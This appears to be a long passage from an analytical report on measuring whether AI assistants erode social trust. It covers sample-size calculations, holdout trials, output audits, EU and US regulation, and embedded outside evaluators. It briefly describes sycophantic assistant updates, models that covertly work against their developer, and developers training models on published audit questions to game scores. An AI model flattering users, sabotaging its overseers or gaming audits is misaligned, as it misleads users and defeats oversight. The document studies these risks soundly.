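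Including contact between people in a model can change its conclusions. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams that copy their more successful neighbours and consult an AI on some decisions. When the AI gave every team the same advice, the teams usually settled on similar approaches too early. That advice helped only if the teams relied on it moderately and could separate the decisions it covered from the rest of their work. Advice tailored to each team preserved more variety and helped under a wider range of conditions.

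So tailoring is a remedy in this simulation but causes the trouble in Egorov and Sonin's model. Both could be right, because the AI in the simulation adapts to a team's circumstances, while the AI in the model adapts to a user's wishes. The simulation can't show whether commercial assistants adapt more to circumstances or to wishes.

Some researchers replace such simple rules with language models that play members of the public. This looks more realistic but adds assumptions that are harder to see. According to the subtitle of *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), the way researchers construct these personas "drives polarization" in the simulated society.

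Models and simulations can still help researchers decide what to measure. Batista and Griffiths' model predicts that confirmation will spread people's beliefs apart without moving the average, and Chandra and colleagues' simulation predicts that making assistants truthful will reduce but not eliminate this effect. Researchers could test the first prediction among real users with a holdout that varied an assistant's agreeableness, if they compared the spread of trust in each group as well as the average.

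## How small an effect can be detected

A holdout can detect a change in trust only if it includes enough people. The number needed depends mainly on the size of the effect, and the larger trials on polarisation and trust have mostly found effects below 0.1 SD.

Researchers plan for this with the minimum detectable effect, which J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, defines as the smallest effect a study has the power to detect. Power is the probability that a study finds an effect that really exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the usual formula:

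minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(1 / *N*₁ + 1 / *N*₂)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. Everything after the 2.8 is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates would be too small to be significant. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors larger (1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8), 80% of estimates are significant.

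With *n* people in each group and an effect of *d* SD, the formula becomes

*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

Detecting an effect of 0.3 SD takes about 175 people per group, and detecting one of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570. The number of people needed quadruples when the effect halves, so detecting the 0.034 SD effect that Velez and colleagues found for covert persuasion takes about 13,600 per group.

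The same formula applies to two national surveys in different years. If 34% of people trust others, the SD is about 0.47, and the smallest change that two surveys of 3,000 people each can reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.47 × √(2 / 3,000), or about 3.4 percentage points. If weighting increases the variance of the estimates by half, which is plausible, the minimum rises to about 4.2 points. A change of 0.034 SD is 1.6 points on this question, and the two surveys would detect it about a quarter of the time even without weighting. Reliably detecting the 1-point fall in the first section's example, about 0.02 SD, would take roughly 39,000 people in each survey.

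### What earlier answers save and what communities cost

Much of the spread in answers about trust comes from lasting differences between people. If researchers ask the same people before and after, they can subtract the part of the later answer that the earlier one predicts. This multiplies the number of people they need by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two answers. With a correlation of 0.7, a trial needs about 800 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, instead of 1,570. Averaging four follow-up surveys would reduce that to about 450, if the correlation between any two surveys were also 0.7.

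With the number of people who finished Velez and colleagues' trial, a simple comparison of the groups would have had a standard error of about 0.040 SD. Adjusting for what the researchers already knew about participants reduced it to 0.018 SD, a gain equivalent to recruiting about five times as many people. Even so, the trial's minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.018, or about 0.05 SD, which is larger than the effect it found. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical trial would reach significance on the same one-sided test only about 60% of the time.

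The yes-or-no trust question benefits less because its answers are unstable. A quarter of Pew's panel changed their answer between 2020 and 2025. If about a third of the panel was trusting, the two answers correlated at only about 0.45, and using the first answer would reduce the required sample by a fifth. The correlation should be higher over a few months, and a scale built from several questions would also help.

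A study that randomises whole communities needs more people than one that randomises individuals. People in the same community resemble each other, so each additional resident adds less information. The required number of people grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number surveyed in each community and the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the total variance that lies between communities. If the ICC is 0.02 and researchers survey 50 people in each community, they need almost twice as many people.

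| Effect | Change in a 34% trust share | People per group | With an earlier answer (*r* = 0.7) | If whole communities are randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 14 points | 175 | 90 | 350 people in 7 communities |
| 0.1 SD | 4.7 points | 1,570 | 800 | 3,100 people in 62 communities |
| 0.034 SD | 1.6 points | 13,600 | 6,900 | 26,900 people in 540 communities |
| 0.02 SD | 0.9 points | 39,000 | 20,000 | 78,000 people in 1,550 communities |

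To detect 0.1 SD with this ICC, researchers need at least 32 communities per group, even if they interview everyone who lives there.

*Sample Size and Power Calculations* (2026), a guide from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, adds compliance to the factors that determine power. If a treatment reaches only half of the people assigned to it, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people. Velez and colleagues' covert arguments reached about half of their participants. If they had reached everyone and moved them all by the estimated 0.068 SD, the trial would have needed about 3,400 people per group instead of 13,600.

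### A detected change may have nothing to do with AI

A large enough survey can establish that trust has changed, but not that assistants changed it, because prices, elections, wars and other media also affect trust. In the 18 countries with three rounds of OECD data, for example, trust in national government dipped and then mostly recovered between 2021 and 2025, while inflation surged, Russia invaded Ukraine, many governments lost office and chatbots spread. Interviewing every adult in those countries would have measured both changes almost perfectly without showing how much of either was due to AI.

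Attributing a change in trust to AI assistants requires a comparison group, which makes the estimate less precise. Suppose researchers survey 3,000 adults under 50 and 3,000 older adults, do the same two years later, and compare the changes in the two groups (difference-in-differences). The result depends on four averages instead of two, so the minimum detectable effect rises from 3.4 points to 3.4 × √2, or 4.8 points. ChatGPT use differs between these age groups by only 29 percentage points, so the comparison would reliably detect an effect only if using ChatGPT changed the share of users who trust others by at least 4.8 / 0.29, or about 17 points.

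In very large datasets, almost every variable turns out to be correlated with every other, a problem psychologists call "crud". Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, cite a suggestion that these background correlations may reach 0.10 in some fields. A correlation of 0.10 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.2 SD between two groups of equal size. A developer with a million survey responses might find that heavy users of its assistant are 0.05 SD less trusting than light users. That difference would be highly statistically significant, but differences of that size are common between groups that differ in age, work or temperament.

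### False alarms and exaggerated effects

Cohesion has many parts, so a careful study measures many outcomes. If AI affects none of 20 independent outcomes and researchers test each at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant result. A government that tested 20 indicators every quarter would get about four false alarms a year.

The simplest way to correct for testing many outcomes is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, each would need a p-value below 0.0025, and a trial would need about 1.9 times as many people to keep its power. Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly less loss of power. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and suits exploratory studies, because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

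Whether and how a study corrects for multiple comparisons matters when its results are close to the significance threshold. In Velez and colleagues' trial, users found the assistant more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Holm's correction raised the p-values for both results from about 0.006 to 0.049. Zhao and colleagues corrected their results for social behaviour but not those for loneliness and mood, because they had registered a prediction about each in advance. A Bonferroni correction for those two tests would have raised the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056. Registering the predictions makes their choice defensible, but the loneliness result depends on that choice, which is another reason to want a replication.

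Small studies also tend to overstate an effect when their results are significant. Suppose the true effect of an assistant on trust is 0.034 SD, and a trial has 200 people in each group. The standard error is 0.1 SD, so an estimate is significant only if it is at least 0.196 SD in either direction, nearly six times the size of the true effect. The trial would reach significance about 6% of the time, and about one in six of those significant results would point in the wrong direction. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated estimates.

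*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) describes a famous pair of psychology experiments, with 30 people each, in which unscrambling words associated with old age seemed to make people walk more slowly. The reported effects were about as strong as the correlation between height and weight among American adults, which should have raised suspicion. The paper also cites a project that repeated studies from prestigious journals. Even when the original finding held up, the new effects were about half the size of the originals.

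Researchers planning a trial of an assistant should not base their expected effect on the most striking earlier result. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest first thinking about how the effect might differ between people. For example, if a fifth of users became less trusting by 0.2 SD, a tenth became more trusting by the same amount and the rest did not change, average trust would fall by 0.02 SD. A trial designed to detect a fall of 0.2 SD would be far too small to detect that average.

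### What a null result can rule out

J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* distinguishes absence of evidence from evidence of absence. If a trial with 200 people per group finds no significant effect on trust, that is only absence of evidence, because the trial would miss a true effect of 0.1 SD about five times in six. *Power calculation for causal inference in social science*, a manual from the evaluation organisation 3ie, calls it unacceptable to conclude from such a study that a programme has no impact.

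The ends of a confidence interval are more informative than whether the result is significant. None of Velez and colleagues' seven weekly surveys found a significant effect, but with standard errors of 0.017 to 0.020 SD, each could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more. These null results are therefore compatible with the 0.034 SD effect found at the end. The shift in the imagined vote on basic income was also not significant, but its interval extended to 3.7 points, enough to change the result of a close referendum.

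To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter. They then check whether a 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between the margin and its negative. If the true effect is zero, the test needs about 17.1 / *margin*² people per group for an 80% chance of passing, with the margin in standard deviations (SD). This is 1,710 people per group for a margin of 0.1 SD and 6,850 for 0.05 SD. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers could reduce these numbers.

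The conclusion can depend on the margin. The 90% interval for the covert persuasion effect runs from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD. With a margin of 0.1 SD, the trial shows that eight weeks of covert argument had a negligible effect, even though the effect is significantly above zero on the trial's one-sided test. With a margin of 0.05 SD, the trial doesn't show that the effect was negligible. Researchers should therefore publish the margin and their reasons for it before they see the results.

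### Do small effects matter?

No calculation can determine what margin is reasonable, and psychologists disagree about how much small effects matter. One difficulty is that small changes in trust can add up. The share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell by 12 points between 1972 and 2018, about a quarter of a point a year. Detecting one year of that decline would take two surveys of roughly half a million people each, yet few people would call the total change negligible.

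Funder and Ozer argue for taking small effects seriously, citing an example that Robert Abelson published in 1985. The correlation between a baseball player's skill and the result of a single turn at bat is only about 0.056. But a player bats around 550 times a season, and by the end the difference between a good and a poor hitter is worth millions of dollars in salary. Funder and Ozer also argue that a highly agreeable student who has 20 social encounters a day could become noticeably more popular within a month, even if agreeableness barely affects any one encounter. Effects can also add up across people. A television advertisement that is very slightly more persuasive than another matters if 30 million people see it.

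They describe a correlation of 0.05 as very small for a single event but potentially consequential before long. Between two groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to a difference of 0.1 SD, about three times the effect of the covert arguments. They add that this holds only if researchers have estimated the effect reliably, and that distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from zero takes about 1,500 people.

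*Small Effects* (Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, 2022) calls small effects indispensable to psychology. It compares psychology with genetics, where many genes each contribute a little to a trait, and argues that demanding large effects rewards exaggeration. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) applies similar reasoning to attitudes, which vary enormously between countries and periods. Migrants often keep their old attitudes for decades in a new economy, which counts against an economic explanation, and genes change too slowly to explain the variation over time. The essay concludes that other people and the media must have a substantial combined effect, although each influence is small.

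Primbs and colleagues reply that nobody should assume that a particular small effect will accumulate. They say that researchers who test for unconscious bias, an example supporters of the idea often cite, have neither demonstrated accumulation nor explained how it would occur. The comparison with genetics also seems weak to them, because geneticists can accurately measure a finite list of genes, while psychologists have coarse questionnaires and no complete list of causes.

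Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, list processes that can enlarge or shrink an effect. Repetition can enlarge it, and so can cascades, as when a Facebook message changed the voting of both its recipients and their close friends. An effect can shrink when people get used to a stimulus, push back against it or return to their usual state. Anvari and colleagues also checked 48 papers that cited *Small Effects*. Of these, 31 cited it to argue that some effect was important, and none of the 48 considered why the effect might not be.

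Baseball is also an unusually favourable example. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* argues that Abelson's assumptions rarely hold in psychology, and that small departures from them can greatly change the long-term effect even if people don't get used to the influence. One such assumption is that luck at one turn at bat is independent of luck at the next. If an influence shifts each of 100 daily measurements by 0.1 SD and the other causes of variation are independent from day to day, it shifts a person's 100-day average by 1 SD of such averages. But people who are unusually trusting today for other reasons will mostly still be so tomorrow. If the correlation between any two days is 0.5, the average shifts by only 0.14 SD.

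The total effect of an assistant depends heavily on how quickly the effect of each conversation fades. Suppose a user has one conversation a month, and each lowers their trust by 0.01 SD. If nothing fades, their trust falls by 0.12 SD after a year. If 40% of the effect remains after each month, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found for political persuasion, the total fall levels off at 0.01 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.017 SD, however long the person keeps using the assistant.

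Adding up an effect across people requires fewer assumptions. A 1-point fall in the share of American adults who trust strangers amounts to 2.6 million people, whether or not the effect grows later. But in a large population even a trivial effect adds up to a large number of people, so Primbs and colleagues recommend comparing an effect with its costs and with other effects in the same field. By that standard, a lasting fall of 0.034 SD in American social trust would be worth knowing about, because it equals 1.6 points, or about six years of the decline between 1972 and 2018. A shift of the same size in opinions about basic income might matter much less.

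An effect can also be small on average but large for a few people. Primbs and colleagues give the example of bulletproof vests, which hardly change a population's death rate because few people are shot at, but make a great difference to those who are. They think this seldom applies in psychology, because most studies recruit people whom the treatment is likely to affect. It may well apply to assistants, because most users ask about work or recipes and only some ask whether to forgive a friend.

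Experiments could test whether effects accumulate, but only with very large samples. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had Americans read one article in each of two surveys a week apart. Each article was either about legalising marijuana, from Fox News or MSNBC, or about grocery shopping. Reading a single Fox article still had a detectable effect in a third survey. But participants were split across nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in each, and the 95% interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one.

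Baum and colleagues calculated how many people a study would need to distinguish the effect of two articles from that of one. Even if the second article had as much effect as the first, the simplest design would need 11,028 people and the full design 33,083. Both would need more if the second article had less effect. They consider samples this large out of reach for most social scientists. A developer whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could get them by recruiting a tiny fraction of its users.

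## A monitoring programme for developers and regulators

A developer can recruit samples that large from its own users, but it cannot survey people who use a rival's assistant or none, and it may be reluctant to publish unfavourable results. A public body can survey anyone but does not control which model a person gets. A monitoring programme therefore needs both, plus outside researchers to hold data that neither should control alone. Researchers have already tried most of the parts of such a programme separately. The table shows one way to combine them.

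| Part | Who runs it | What it yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and alarm thresholds, fixed in advance | An independent board | A public rule for interpreting results | Effects nobody thought of |
| A standing panel of randomly chosen adults, with usage data from those who consent | A statistics office or a group of universities | Trends in trust among users and non-users | What caused a trend |
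| Weekly output audits | Outside researchers | A dated record of how answers change | How the answers affect people |
| A holdout at major releases | The developer, with an outside team collecting the survey answers | The effect of an update on its users | Effects on everyone else |
| A withdrawal trial every year | A university group with public money | The effect of going without assistants for some weeks | Slow effects, and which feature is responsible |
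| A few trials that randomise whole communities | A public research funder, with universities or employers | Effects that pass from one person to another | Small effects, and anything that reaches the whole country |

### Deciding beforehand what counts as an alarm

The board would first publish a short list of outcomes, such as trust in strangers, trust in courts and the press, warmth towards the other party's voters, and time spent with other people. A short list would lead to fewer false alarms. The board should list the spread of answers as well as the average, because Batista and Griffiths' model implies that a sycophantic chatbot can split a population without changing its average belief. It should also name in advance the groups it will examine separately, such as people who ask an assistant for personal advice.

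The board then has to decide how large an effect matters. One defensible margin is 0.05 SD among an assistant's users, or about 2.4 percentage points on the usual yes-or-no trust question. If 30% of adults use the assistant, an effect of that size changes the national share of adults who trust others by about 0.7 points. That equals nearly three years of the American decline in trust, at the average rate between 1972 and 2018. Another board might reasonably choose 0.03 or 0.1 SD.

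With a margin of 0.05 SD, the rule for a holdout could be:

- If the whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the margin, the developer changes the assistant or publicly justifies leaving it alone.
- If the interval includes the margin, the holdout continues.
- If the interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05 SD, the holdout ends and the update stays.

The rule should cover gains as well as losses. An update that raises trust by 0.1 SD may benefit people, or it may make the assistant more likely to tell them that a dishonest contractor means well.

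### One agreeable update, from March to September

In this invented example, 30% of a country's adults use the same assistant, and on 1 March its developer releases an update that makes it more agreeable. A fifth of its users ask it about friends, partners and relatives. The update lowers these users' trust in other people by 0.05 SD after three months and 0.1 SD after six, and has no effect on anyone else. After six months, trust has fallen by an average of 0.02 SD among the assistant's users and 0.006 SD among all adults.

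The auditors would notice the change first. Each week they send the assistant 200 one-sided accounts of quarrels, five times each, and count the replies that take the user's side without asking about the other person's. The share rises from 40% to 55% in the first week of March. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than about 4 points, so the auditors can be confident that the assistant's behaviour has changed, but they do not know whether the change matters to anyone. They would be justified in asking the developer for an explanation and reading a sample of the replies closely. If some of the replies encouraged delusions or dangerous decisions, the developer should withdraw the update at once, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, without waiting for evidence about trust.

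The panel would be slower and less certain. Of its 20,000 members, about 6,000 use the assistant, and 1,200 of those discuss personal matters with it. If half of the 1,200 share their usage data, researchers can identify 600 people who are likely to be affected. They might compare these with 600 panel members who take similar problems to a rival assistant. If people's answers before and after the update correlate at 0.7, this comparison has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the fall by September. But people choose their assistants, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and the rival may also have been updated. A difference between the groups would therefore justify a larger holdout, but it would not be enough to show that the update caused it.

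The national average would not help, because the smallest change that a panel of 20,000 people answering twice could reliably detect is about 0.015 SD, more than twice the change that occurred.

The holdout gives the clearest evidence. Before the release, the developer invites people who have often asked for personal advice. Of those who agree, it randomly assigns 5,000 to keep the old version and 5,000 to get the new one. In June the estimated effect is about −0.05 SD (interval −0.08 to −0.02). The update has probably lowered trust, but the interval includes the margin, so the holdout continues. In September the estimate is about −0.10 SD (interval −0.13 to −0.07), and the developer should make the assistant less agreeable for everybody and check whether trust recovers. If the developer had recruited 10,000 ordinary users instead, the average effect would have been only 0.02 SD, and the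 holdout would have missed it about seven times in ten.

By September, though, most users will have had the update for six months. The developer could avoid this by giving the new version only to the trial group at first, but few companies would delay a release for half a year to measure trust. A compromise is to run the audit on each update before release and delay only those that markedly change the assistant's behaviour. This would also save money. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, and a long holdout for each would have meant running several old models at once.

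A holdout can also measure some effects on people close to the users. Participants could each nominate a friend or relative, who would answer a few questions if willing. In an experiment, Argyle and colleagues found that an AI assistant affected its users' conversation partners, and a flattering assistant might similarly affect a sister its user complains about.

The yearly withdrawal trial would almost certainly not detect the update's effect. With 3,000 participants, it can reliably detect a change from last year's result only if the change is about 0.08 SD or more, and the update has changed the average user's trust by 0.02 SD. The trial is useful for the broader question of whether people see more of each other when they go without assistants. If they did so year after year, that would justify experiments to find the responsible feature, and perhaps advice to users, but not reversing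 this particular update.

A trial with about 60 communities would also miss the update's effect. It could reliably detect only changes of about 0.1 SD or more in a community's average trust, so effects on other people would need to be more than fifteen times as large as the direct effect on users for the trial to detect them. Its results would also arrive a year or two late. Funders should use such trials for changes with large ambient effects, such as hospitals starting to use assistants to answer patients. If trust in the hospitals fell, the remedy might be a rule that patients can always reach a person, rather than a change to how agreeable the model is.

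### What the law requires

EU law comes closest to requiring some of this. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) also lists civic discourse and media pluralism. Neither source lists social trust, but it would be hard to assess civic discourse seriously without considering whether citizens trust each other.

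It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web. OpenAI counts 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, who are only some of ChatGPT's users there. The assistant may not search when someone asks whether to forgive a friend, so the agreeable update would have most of its effect in the chat function, which the designation may not cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could fall under the Act as a "related system" of the search engine. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI might not have to assess the update's main effect.

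The DSA requires a new risk assessment every year, and another before a company introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. A much more agreeable personality for an assistant might count as such a feature. But the Act largely lets the company choose its method, so it could assess risks to civic discourse by testing the assistant's answers, without asking users anything. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service subject to these rules for very large services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The same personality change in Claude would trigger none of these duties unless the Commission designated Claude as well.

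The Act's rules on data access may be more useful. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request a company's data to study systemic risks or check whether its remedies work. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers studying ChatGPT might ask for the dates of updates, results of A/B tests or counts of conversations by topic. Other researchers have a right only to the service's publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations. Researchers can't use either right to get survey answers that nobody collected, so somebody would still need to set up the panel and the holdout.

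The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates models as well as services. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to "society as a whole". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can comply. It singles out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An assistant that flatters people to keep them happy does not fit easily under manipulation. A developer could examine its effect on trust as one of the other risks to society that companies following the code must consider, but neither the Act nor the code requires a population survey.

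American proposals focus on dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. None of these provisions would require anyone to measure effects on a population. A regulator that licenses models could make a holdout a condition of approval, but it would have to approve the model first and keep the power to revise its decision six months later.

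### What outside assessors examine

Both Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside assessors in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into those categories. The consulting firm Accenture will test models, their alignment and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

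A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of the assessors' initial scope as alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". These stages come before any effects on the public. Apollo, for example, will look for signs that models covertly work against OpenAI, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings.

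Transluce's work comes closest to the subject of trust. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Better tests of manipulation would improve an output audit, but Transluce will not survey users. Social scientists had more relevant access in Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, but they could not ask users about trust either.

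Assessors could still help with a holdout by checking that the developer assigned people at random and did not change the comparison group's model partway through. Readers of the 2020 Facebook trials waited a year before Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta's emergency changes had affected the comparison group. But under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An assessor who heard about a mid-trial change from an engineer might therefore be unable to report it. Apollo could at least warn readers by saying that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

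Developers can redact much of the evidence in an outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. An earlier METR review had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions. The review relied on a single internal report, so there was probably less to protect. Answers to a trust survey contain no trade secrets, and an outside team that collects them itself can publish them without asking the developer.

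Critics doubt that the assessors have enough independence or access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, but the point about revocation still holds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

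A holdout is especially easy to revoke, because the developer can end it in month four if the results at month three look bad. Registering the trial publicly would make stopping early embarrassing, and a legal duty to finish would make it difficult. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. The proposal could include access for survey researchers and a commitment to finish any holdout that a developer starts.

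### Privacy, political pressure and consent

Unlike Clio, a panel has to follow the same people for years, so its members would have to accept more intrusion. Researchers should therefore reduce the amount of data that could leak. Software on a member's own device could sort conversations by topic and send researchers only monthly counts, for example four about work and two about a quarrel with a sister. This would also protect the sister, who never agreed to take part. But nobody could later check whether the software had sorted a conversation correctly, and some people with the most sensitive conversations would still refuse to join.

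It is less obvious how to stop a government misusing the results. Governments already survey trust in themselves, but an assistant gives them a way to change the answers. A minister who learned that an assistant was lowering confidence in the government could press its developer to correct this. In Guriev and colleagues' study, mobile internet exposed real corruption, so a regulator with a target for trust in government would have had a reason to censor the internet.

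Regulators should have no power to order a change to an assistant merely because trust in government has fallen. They could act if audits showed that the assistant's answers about the government were false or slanted. The body that runs the panel should be separate from the regulator and publish its results to everyone at the same time. These safeguards would do little in a country where the government controls the statistics office, and it might be better not to build the panel there.

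Many people will also dislike a company experimenting on its users' beliefs. Facebook caused an outcry in 2014 when the public learned that it had altered the feeds of almost 700,000 people, without asking them, to see whether their moods would change. A developer that releases an update to everyone may change beliefs too, but it has no comparison group with which to measure the change. People in a holdout would at least have agreed to take part, and the developer would have considered both versions fit for ordinary users. An outside ethics committee should reject any trial that deliberately makes an assistant worse. The researchers who told chatbots to flatter or persuade people used paid volunteers, and a developer has no good reason to do the same to its customers.

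Nobody knows how much trust a society ought to have, but the programme only needs thresholds for the size of a change. When a change crosses a threshold, researchers would look for its cause. If an assistant has lowered trust in a hospital that did not deserve that trust, the hospital needs to change rather than the assistant. Some cases will remain disputed, such as an assistant that makes people warier of strangers and also saves some of them from fraud. A board can publish both effects and explain why it weighed them as it did, but people who value openness to strangers more than safety may reasonably disagree.

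Once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer that wanted a better score could train its assistant to mention how honest most people are, which might improve survey answers without changing how people treat each other. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to limit their emissions fully only during official tests, and a developer could similarly train a model on an audit's published questions. Behavioural measures, such as whether people return lost wallets, are harder to manipulate. Auditors can also use a fixed set of public questions for the long-term record and a changing set that they don't publish in advance. If an assistant improves only on the public questions, its developer has probably trained it to do well on them.
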